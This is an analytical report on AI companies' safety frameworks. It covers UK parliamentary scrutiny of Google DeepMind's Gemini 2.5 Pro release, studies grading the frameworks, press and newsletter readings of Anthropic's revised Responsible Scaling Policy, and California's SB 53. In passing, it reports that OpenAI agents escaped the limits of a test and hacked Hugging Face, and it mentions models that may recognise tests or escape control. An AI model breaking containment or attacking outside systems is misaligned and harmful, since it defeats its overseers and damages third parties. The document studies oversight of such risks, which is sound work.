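The complaint about content concerned the system card. The signatories didn't mention Google's safety framework, its thresholds or the cyber warning in the May card. They could have raised the framework under Paragraph VIII, which also covers outside assessment of whether a framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. They didn't ask Google about either, or about what had happened to the response plan.

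Google DeepMind replied through the press that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said it tested its models thoroughly, with AISI and other outsiders among the testers, and had done the same for Gemini 2.5. Fortune published this statement the same day, in Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. A reader could easily have concluded from the article that AISI had tested the model before its public release.

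Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March. It also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had now answered the best-founded complaint in the letter, five months late, but it had given its critics a more serious one, because a test after release can't inform the decision to release.

It is harder to say whether this broke the Seoul commitments. Paragraph I requires an assessment before deployment, but companies only have to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Google's home government is the US, not the UK. The parliamentarians might have had a better case under the 2023 Bletchley agreement, in which companies said they would let governments test their next models before release. They didn't cite it, and when they wrote, they didn't yet know when AISI had received the model.

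Like Google, OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February, and xAI still had none for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group had picked Google because DeepMind was nearby, in London.

The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt Google's relations with the government. In December the company signed a new research agreement with AISI, which Isaac and Larter (2025) describe in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. That month a member of the House of Lords asked how ministers would ensure safety evaluation and transparency in a wider partnership between Google DeepMind and DSIT. Lloyd (2025), in *Google*, began her answer by describing the memorandum behind the partnership as non-binding.

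### The committee's letter and half a reply

By 2026 MPs were asking less about individual promises and more about whether promises were enough. In April one MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, answered that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". Under that approach a health regulator might check how a hospital uses a model, but nobody is responsible for checking the developer's own thresholds, because these apply before the hospital receives the model.

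Then in July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to Narayan, by now Minister for AI with a seat at the cabinet table. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), contained four questions about AI safety. She asked:

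- what the incident implied for Britain's approach to AI safety;
- which reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether they were adequate;
- what ministers had discussed with developers about containment, and how confident they were in developers' testing before release;
- whether voluntary commitments remained sufficient, or whether the government was considering legal requirements.

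Onwurah's third question would have required officials to say what they knew about companies' conduct. But she didn't ask whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, so a minister could have answered every question without reading any company's framework.

The other half of the letter concerned ARIA, a public body that funds research, whose chairman had taken a job at Anthropic. The science minister answered that half on time, on 18 September, discussing ARIA at length and writing that the Minister for AI would "respond separately" on AI safety (McDonald, 2026). No separate reply appears to have been published.

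Three days after Onwurah's letter, Narayan described the summer's incidents and the rapid growth in models' abilities in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). The statement was addressed to the whole House and was not a reply to the committee's questions. By the time a reply was due, the committee was losing its authority to ask them, because the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had abolished DSIT. MPs were due to narrow the committee's remit to the Government Office for Science on 14 September, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026).

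Scrutiny of the government's AI policy moved to the business committee under Liam Byrne, who also wrote to the minister. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and enclosed an article he had written for The Times. His reply is the closest thing to a published answer to Onwurah's last question, but it leaves open whether ministers thought the voluntary commitments were working.

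### The law that ministers had promised

Labour had said it would replace some of these promises with law. Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. In *Safety of AI*, the Labour MP Mary Glindon tells constituents that the government is committed to binding requirements on developers of the most advanced models. But by February 2025, according to TIME, the government had delayed its plans to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

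In the autumn of 2026 Narayan was still reluctant to legislate. He told an event at the Labour conference that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer at CMS replied that he was overstating this, because copyright owners usually enforce their rights through civil suits. Even if Narayan was right, most advanced models that people use in Britain come from American and Chinese companies, which can train them elsewhere.

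He sounded firmer on 12 October, when he said in a speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He opened with the factory laws of the early nineteenth century, which had achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. A safety framework without an inspector is in much the same position as those early laws, except that the company it governs also wrote it.

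Days later the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). This power could help the government check whether companies follow their safety frameworks, but it is different from a duty on developers to publish a framework and follow it.

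Byrne's committee opened an inquiry in October and questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, along with AISI. Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), came out on 18 November. The MPs found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to models before release or any action when a company and the government disagreed about a model's safety.

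They listed ten gaps. The first is that nobody has defined which risks are acceptable, although ministers at Seoul had agreed to work on shared thresholds. Another is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. In the summer of 2025, an independent verifier could have told MPs what Google had tested before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of leaving them to rely on what the company chose to tell journalists.

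## 2025: what researchers found when they graded the texts

While ministers avoided saying whether any company had kept its promises, researchers outside government graded the frameworks. In the most detailed attempt, a SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

### How SaferAI reached its scores

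The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Within a group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most for managing risk. A company scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% on one it only acknowledges, 25% on one it partly addresses with few details, and so on up to 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

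| Group | Highest | Lowest | Median | Best marks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | Cohere, Microsoft and Naver, 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and measuring it | OpenAI, 28% | Cohere, 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | xAI, 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | Cohere, 7% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% | 18% | 54% |

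The last column shows what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve.

Some of the gaps are large. Nine companies scored zero on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company says what probability of severe harm it would accept. The median score for plans to deal with a model that escapes its developer's control was 6%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

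One criterion the researchers used to score the texts was whether a company had stated, at least in words, the most risk it would accept in each area.

- Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from long-form fraud and scams. It got 75%.
- xAI gives figures for misuse: more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. It sets no limit for loss of control, so it got 50%.
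- Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and doesn't define the phrase. It got 10%.

SaferAI gave more weight to covering every area than to being easy to check. Another grader might have ranked xAI above Meta, since xAI's figures are easier to check than Meta's list of scenarios.

Meta's 75% is averaged with much lower scores. Meta got 10% on a companion criterion, which requires the limit to be expressed as a probability multiplied by a severity, and hardly any company got anything for explaining how it had set its limit. Meta therefore scores 22% for acceptable risk as a whole. Its thresholds and its promise to halt development raise its score for the second group of criteria to 27%, and averaging that with the other three groups gives 21% overall.

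Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their criteria come from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop these practices, and they call the result an aspirational benchmark. They also think vague wording may be appropriate if a framework is mainly a tool for a company to learn from, but not if outsiders are meant to hold the company to it.

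The youth of the field explains the low scores on measuring risk better than the low scores on governance. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and even the best passages on measuring risk, taken together, score only 39%. But banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors. The best passages on governance together score 75%, while the median is 20%, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything.

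### What companies did about their White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies' conduct instead of their frameworks in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies, most of which signed in 2023, had made eight commitments to the White House. The researchers turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find flaws. They answered "yes" only if the company itself had published evidence by the end of 2024.

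OpenAI got 25 of the 30 (83%) and Apple got four (13%). The average was 53%. The six Frontier Model Forum members all scored at least 66% and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The Forum shouldn't be credited with this gap. Its members are large AI developers, while some of the other signatories largely don't build models, so promises about protecting model weights don't suit those companies well. The members had also signed in the first round, which might suggest that early signatories were more committed, but Inflection signed then too, without being a member, and scored only 36.7%. Membership itself accounts for about three percentage points of the 34-point gap, because companies mostly earned one of the 30 points through it.

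This comes closer than SaferAI's study to checking adherence, because it concerns what companies did. But only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, so a zero may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. For example, eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public.

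Some of the grading was generous. Companies got full marks for watermarking if they had no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation.

### Other close readings

METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks gives no grades, but readers can disagree even about which elements a framework contains. METR lists eight frameworks as having conditions for halting development, and xAI's isn't one of them. Stelling and colleagues, however, gave xAI 50% for its policy on halting development, the highest mark on that criterion, and gave five of METR's eight 25% or less. xAI had written that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and readers can disagree about whether that is a partial commitment to halt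 development or none.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, read a single framework and asked how strongly it pushes OpenAI's leaders towards or away from an action. It might demand the action, request it, encourage it, merely allow it, discourage it or refuse it. They reserve "demand" and "refuse" for constraints that nobody can work around. They found that the framework:

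- requests tests in only three of 24 categories of AI risk;
- encourages the release of models with a "medium" capability for severe harm;
- allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones;
- demands nothing.

The last finding rests partly on the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no text could require anything, not even a statute. The finding about medium capability is also overstated, because leaving out a level permits a release without encouraging it. OpenAI had dropped the "medium" level because it made no practical difference to the company's work.

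Coggins and colleagues are more convincing about who holds power. OpenAI's chief executive can make decisions without the internal safety group, appoints its members and controls its resources. SaferAI read the same passages and gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee, but only 50% for that committee's ability to challenge management. Both groups noticed the same weakness, but it is one of 65 criteria in SaferAI's total.

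The Future of Life Institute grades companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks. In its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the best grade for a framework was a C. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for their frameworks. In the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

Anthropic's grade rose even though, between the last two editions, the company had withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers praised the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review. The panel had also gained a member, and not every reviewer grades every subject, so the higher grade could reflect a better text, different graders or both.

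At the bottom of the list, xAI got a D and had a published framework. Alibaba and Z.ai hadn't published one but still got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. Readers couldn't tell from the grades alone which of the three had a framework.

Axios pointed out that several of the panel's members are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last overall, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the index as a whole, but it doesn't explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks, since Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish one and hadn't.

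All these grades apply to one version of a text. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. (Zhu counted a change that both weakened and strengthened a commitment as a weakening, which raises the figure.) For 64% of the important changes, the company's own account of the revision left out what had changed or in which direction. The figure was 30% on a more lenient standard that gives credit for mentioning the general topic. Companies left out weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% versus 52% on the strict standard). A grade can therefore go out of date without the company announcing anything that would prompt a new assessment.

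### Why Anthropic can score 82% and 34%

Anthropic's results vary enormously between gradings.

| Grading | Anthropic's result | What the graders read | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge reviewers, 2023 | 82% | Its reply to the British government | 42 practices on the government's list |
| SaferAI, 2024 | 2.2 out of 5 | All its public documents | Risk-management practice |
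| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 80% | Its published evidence of conduct | 30 excerpts from the White House text |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | 34% | Its framework only | 65 criteria from high-risk industries |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | B- | Evidence sheets on its framework | Each reviewer's own judgement |

Most of the difference between 82% and 34% probably comes from the criteria the graders used. The companies had seen the British government's list in advance, and some were already doing much of what it contained. SaferAI's list includes things that no AI company does. For instance, all twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A criterion like that lowers every company's score without changing the ranking.

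The scores also depend on how graders award partial credit. The Cambridge reviewers gave doubtful cases half marks, while SaferAI could give a partial treatment only a quarter.

The gradings agree much more on which company is ahead. Anthropic came first in all of these except the White House study, where it was one question behind OpenAI. They agree less on the companies below Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say the rankings differ because they count only explicit commitments in the framework, while others also count safety research and model cards. ESG rating agencies disagree for much the same reason.

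### Who chose the criteria, and whether graders agree

SaferAI took its criteria from a risk-management proposal that three of the study's six authors had helped to write. It had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses this, and G42's score needn't reflect favouritism, because a company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally include what SaferAI thinks important. But SaferAI was still grading a framework it had helped to write against its own criteria. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's list of topics and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems.

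Only some of the graders measured how often they disagreed. In the White House study, two researchers separately answered all 480 questions and gave the same answer 75.6% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The researchers disagreed on 117 answers, or about seven per company, and settled these by discussion with their co-authors. Different graders could easily have scored a company ten points higher or lower.

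The paper also gives two different average scores for protecting model weights, 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible if, as it also reports, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none got full marks.

SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how much two people scoring separately would have differed. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

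Zhu used a language model from the Claude family for the first round of coding, then ran the task three more times. The new runs agreed closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, scoring at least 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But runs of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and no human coded the texts independently of Zhu. The model's developer, Anthropic, was also one of the companies under study.

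### Whether a company could raise its score by adding words

On SaferAI's scale, a hypothetical company could score 54%, triple the median, just by copying passages from its rivals' frameworks. It would not have to run any extra tests.

The scores depend on how companies word their frameworks. Amazon got 74% for protecting its model weights after describing its security over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. xAI got zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", though its actual security might be good. Google DeepMind lost marks in its September 2025 version for replacing the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", but the councils may still meet.

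To score well, a company would have to make specific promises and accept the legal risk they bring, because padding its framework with vague sentences would earn few marks. That legal risk is probably lower for a company some way behind the leaders, since fewer people are watching it. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies outside the leading five have the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria.

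SaferAI's researchers saw only the texts, so a company could score 100% for a measure it had described very well but never used. The scale obscures this by defining 100% partly as "exemplary" implementation. When SaferAI released an earlier round of these ratings, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) accordingly told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

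### Whether any government used the grades

No government appears to have publicly cited one of these grades in a decision about a company. When the first ratings came out in 2024, SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Time that they would "fill a hole" until governments did their own assessments.

Officials very likely knew about some of this work. METR partners with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, and David Krueger, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, was a founding research director at AISI. Officials could easily have used the findings privately, but these links aren't evidence that any of them did.

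The government-backed *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions several analyses that question whether the frameworks are clear and their thresholds robust. It calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain and notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies comply with them. It gives no scores in that passage.

Policy's influence on this research is easier to see than the reverse. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant provisions of the EU's code of practice and American state laws, including SB 53, and METR now quotes the code and SB 53 alongside the companies' texts.

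The grades may have had more effect on companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute that publishes the index, told Axios that it was already influencing companies' internal discussions. He saw the survey responses from five of the nine companies as a sign of interest, but answering a survey does not show that a company changed its framework.

SaferAI published an explanation and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 marks, with quotations from the frameworks. An official who distrusted the percentages could still have used this material to write to each company and ask why it used "may" in a particular promise.

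## February 2026: how newsletters and general news outlets read Anthropic's new policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its best-known promise, to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Time, Semafor, two GovAI researchers and a newsletter writer all covered the 19-page document. Their accounts only partly support the idea that the specialists read it and the general reporters didn't.

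### What Anthropic changed

The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, for example, but says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide measures on its own.

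Some of Anthropic's earlier promises have become recommendations. Williams and Freund note that one of these was to have security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had also promised to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from any model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, but it no longer makes that promise.

Anthropic mainly argues that a careful developer can't keep the world safe by pausing alone, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

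The company added several things in return:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap**, which is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments". One goal was to get better at breaking its own filters than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records it as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, though Anthropic was also the judge.
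- **Risk Reports**, every three to six months. These cover released models and some internal ones, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists limitations of its own argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.
- **External review**, in which outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic read a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their opinion.

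Anthropic says it will work towards regular external review, but requires it only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. In February, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, so they may well be too late to influence a release.

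### When Anthropic must still delay

Anthropic kept a limited duty to delay in an appendix on competitors. It describes three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
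| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

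The table leaves out a likely situation in which Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival is careful while the other is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it wouldn't be in the lead and its competitors wouldn't all be careful.

The result is the same if Anthropic can't tell how careful the other rival is, because it needs "strong evidence" before the duty applies. This reverses the burden of proof. Under the old footnote, Anthropic kept its safeguards unless a rival was dangerously careless, but under the appendix it can carry on unless its rivals are careful or far behind.

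Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. On its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers had noticed two unclear passages in version 3.0, which it reworded in version 3.1 on 2 April. The definition of the research threshold referred to doubling the rate of progress, which could have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do. It also made explicit that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in July, Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. That partly addresses the gap, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause.

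Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic narrowed the research threshold so that it would not count as reached if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but something else was slowing it down, leaving overall progress steady. Because Anthropic now uses this threshold to define a "highly capable" model, the change also limits the duty to delay and the requirement for external review.

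In November Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, and that both statements can be true. Someone who read only one of Anthropic's two documents could easily have misunderstood the company's position.

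### Time's interview and the short stories

Time broke the news with an interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan told the reporter, Billy Perrigo, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. Perrigo also quoted Chris Painter of METR, who worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without setting off an alarm.

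Time described the change as Anthropic dropping its central safety pledge. Kaplan denied that it was a U-turn, but Time's description was fair. Anthropic calls the new approach a change from its previous policy. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from implied promises to pause.

Time overstated how strict the old policy was. It reported that the policy had "categorically barred" Anthropic from training models above a certain level without appropriate safeguards, but the policy's footnote on careless rivals allowed an exception.

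The mistake was easy to make. The old policy's opening sentence contained no exception, and Anthropic's staff had encouraged the stricter reading. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, later wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look more ironclad than they were. He included himself among the employees who had acted poorly.

Other outlets relied on Time. Futurism based its account on the Kaplan interview. Semafor ran a brief of about 120 words that quoted the interview and an unnamed board member. According to the brief, Anthropic used to stop training unless it could be "certain" that a model would be safe. The actual standard required safeguards to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which is much weaker than certainty.

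Semafor described the replacement only as "more flexible responses". Its readers learned what Anthropic had given up and roughly why, but nothing about Risk Reports, external review or the conditions for a delay. A legislator who had read only this brief could have complained about the lost promise but wouldn't have known to ask for the next Risk Report or to ask who would review it.

### The long readings

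Williams and Freund published about 3,500 words within three weeks. They compared the old and new versions section by section and noticed several easily missed changes. The new policy dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and hacking without explanation, although they add in a footnote that the old policy had only kept hacking under assessment and never made it a formal category.

They also explained that the old promise had always been conditional, so they worried less about losing it than other critics did. They first reacted negatively to the new policy but became more positive as they studied it, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the roadmap. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

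Even GovAI's careful reading was incomplete at first. On 17 March, GovAI added information about Anthropic's promise to match competitors' better safeguards. The piece covers the duties to delay in only part of a sentence, so a reader wouldn't learn what evidence Anthropic needs before those duties apply.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter on AI, published the longest reading of the policy in two posts under the name thezvi. The first, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appeared on 1 April and discussed whether Anthropic had broken its word, mostly through exchanges between the company's staff and its critics. The second, two days later, went through the policy, the roadmap and the first Risk Report, which is 104 pages long. Together the posts run to over 15,000 words, considerably more than the policy itself.

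Mowshowitz noticed the gap in the appendix and asked what Anthropic would do about a strong competitor with worse safety measures. He called this the most likely scenario and presumed the company would go ahead. He also pointed out that Anthropic promises to make a "strong argument" for safety but decides for itself what counts as one.

However, he misread one of the duties. He wrote that if Anthropic tried hard to match careful competitors and couldn't, it wouldn't delay. In that situation, the appendix requires Anthropic to delay until it catches up. The exemption he described applies only when a single competitor has a better safeguard. Later in the post he separated the two cases, but he still didn't mention the required delay.

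He had warned his readers that he was paying less attention than usual to the exact wording, because Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes and so everything depends on whether people trust the company. That is a reasonable view of how much the text binds Anthropic, but readers need the exact wording to notice when it changes. The research threshold he discussed on 3 April, for example, had changed the day before.

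| Reading | Published | Length | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 February | News article | Interview with Kaplan; comment from METR |
| Semafor | After Time | About 120 words | Time; an unnamed board member |
| Williams and Freund | By 17 March | About 3,500 words | Old and new policies; Karnofsky's explanation |
| Mowshowitz | 1 and 3 April | Over 15,000 words | Policy, roadmap and Risk Report; news coverage; posts by staff and critics |

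### An earlier promise that disappeared

Anthropic's first policy used numbered safety levels. The company promised to define the requirements for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. This promise was important because without it, Anthropic could have built a more dangerous model before deciding what would make the next one too dangerous to build.

Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It disclosed the change in the changelog at the back of the policy, saying that the promise added unnecessary complexity. But on its web page of updates, Anthropic describes the revision as minor. It mentions a new promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, but not the promise that this replaced.

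In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards of its third level. General coverage was mostly about the model and those safeguards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum compared Anthropic's 2023 promise about the next level with what the company had done.

This case fits the idea that specialists read more closely. A reporter who began with the launch announcement had little reason to look for a sentence that had been removed from the policy. Noticing the removal took someone who remembered the old text or read the changelog to the end. But the post appeared weeks after Anthropic had dropped the promise, so even specialist coverage came too late for anyone to object before the change took effect.

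### What each kind of reader could do

General reporters were faster than the newsletters, and only Time had an Anthropic executive, Kaplan, who would answer questions on the record. Mowshowitz also used Kaplan's quotes, so his long post depended partly on Time's reporting. Time presumably also reached far more people than either newsletter, including legislators who would never read a 15,000-word post.

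General reporters have also covered companies more closely than this. In 2025 Fortune checked Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro against the company's promises, and in 2026 it reported on possible violations of SB 53. The clearest divide in February was between outlets that did their own reporting and those that summarised someone else's. A GovAI researcher and a Time reporter both had to gather information themselves, whereas Semafor could have written its brief from a single article and a quote.

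The specialists' main advantage was knowing the earlier versions. They could recognise a change that the company hadn't advertised, and they knew which employees to ask about it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had led the Cambridge review in 2023, asked on social media when Anthropic had decided that its commitments were not firm. Thomas replied that staff had been able to see early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. After January 2025, Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy, both still describing a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

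These connections also have a drawback. GovAI had given companies private feedback on their frameworks, and many of the people Mowshowitz quotes had argued with Anthropic's staff for years. Some felt personally misled. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Readers with that history are more likely to notice a broken promise, but they may spend less time on what replaced it. Thomas had expected this and asked critics to examine the new policy as well as the old promise.

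### Who reacted

No official or legislator appears to have responded publicly to the change in the weeks after it, so there is no reaction to trace to Time or any other source. Anthropic did have a public dispute with the Department of War around that time, but Mowshowitz describes the company's red lines in that dispute as concerning autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

Officials may also have had less reason to study version 3.0 than its importance suggests. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator might reasonably start there and treat the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's own business, but that would be a mistake if the regulator wanted to know when Anthropic thinks it should stop.

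Anthropic gave the clearest response to close reading when it reworded the policy after readers pointed out the two unclear passages. It didn't name the readers, who could have been newsletter writers, researchers, officials or its own employees.

In November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation alongside steps the company had taken voluntarily.

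Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Six weeks is a real delay, but whether it is an extended one is debatable, and the cost is unclear. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

The delay also isn't good evidence that the new policy works. Version 3.0 has no threshold for hacking, the risk that Anthropic gave as its reason for the delay. The company seems to have used the freedom to pause that it spelled out in April, and it could equally have released the model on time.

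## 2025 and 2026: laws that require a published framework, and what officials may check

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, California had been requiring large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework for less than two months. New York and Illinois finalized the text of similar laws later that year, and the European Union already had a code of practice that asks companies for a framework. Officials can act against a company under any of these texts, but only EU officials could plausibly do so on the grounds that its framework is too weak.

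### California

SB 53 applies to very few companies. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "large frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

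- national and international standards and industry best practice;
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- safeguards for models that might pose a catastrophic risk;
- review of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use;
- assessment by outsiders;
- updates to the framework;
- security of unreleased model weights;
- response to serious safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from the company's own use of its models.

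The act sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company must describe how it defines its thresholds, but it may set them wherever it likes, and it doesn't have to promise to stop when it reaches one. The law firm guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes the item on outsiders as a policy commitment in the company's own words, which doesn't oblige the company to hire an auditor.

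Halden AI, the invented company with the three-sentence policy, would fail a coverage check against this list because its policy doesn't mention standards, outside assessment, the security of weights, incidents or internal use. It could fix this by adding five sentences, such as "Halden consults outside experts where appropriate". California's attorney general could argue that such a sentence doesn't describe an approach, but would have no official standard to cite.

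The company must comply with whatever framework it writes. If it fails to, only the attorney general can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies if the company publishes no compliant framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or its compliance.

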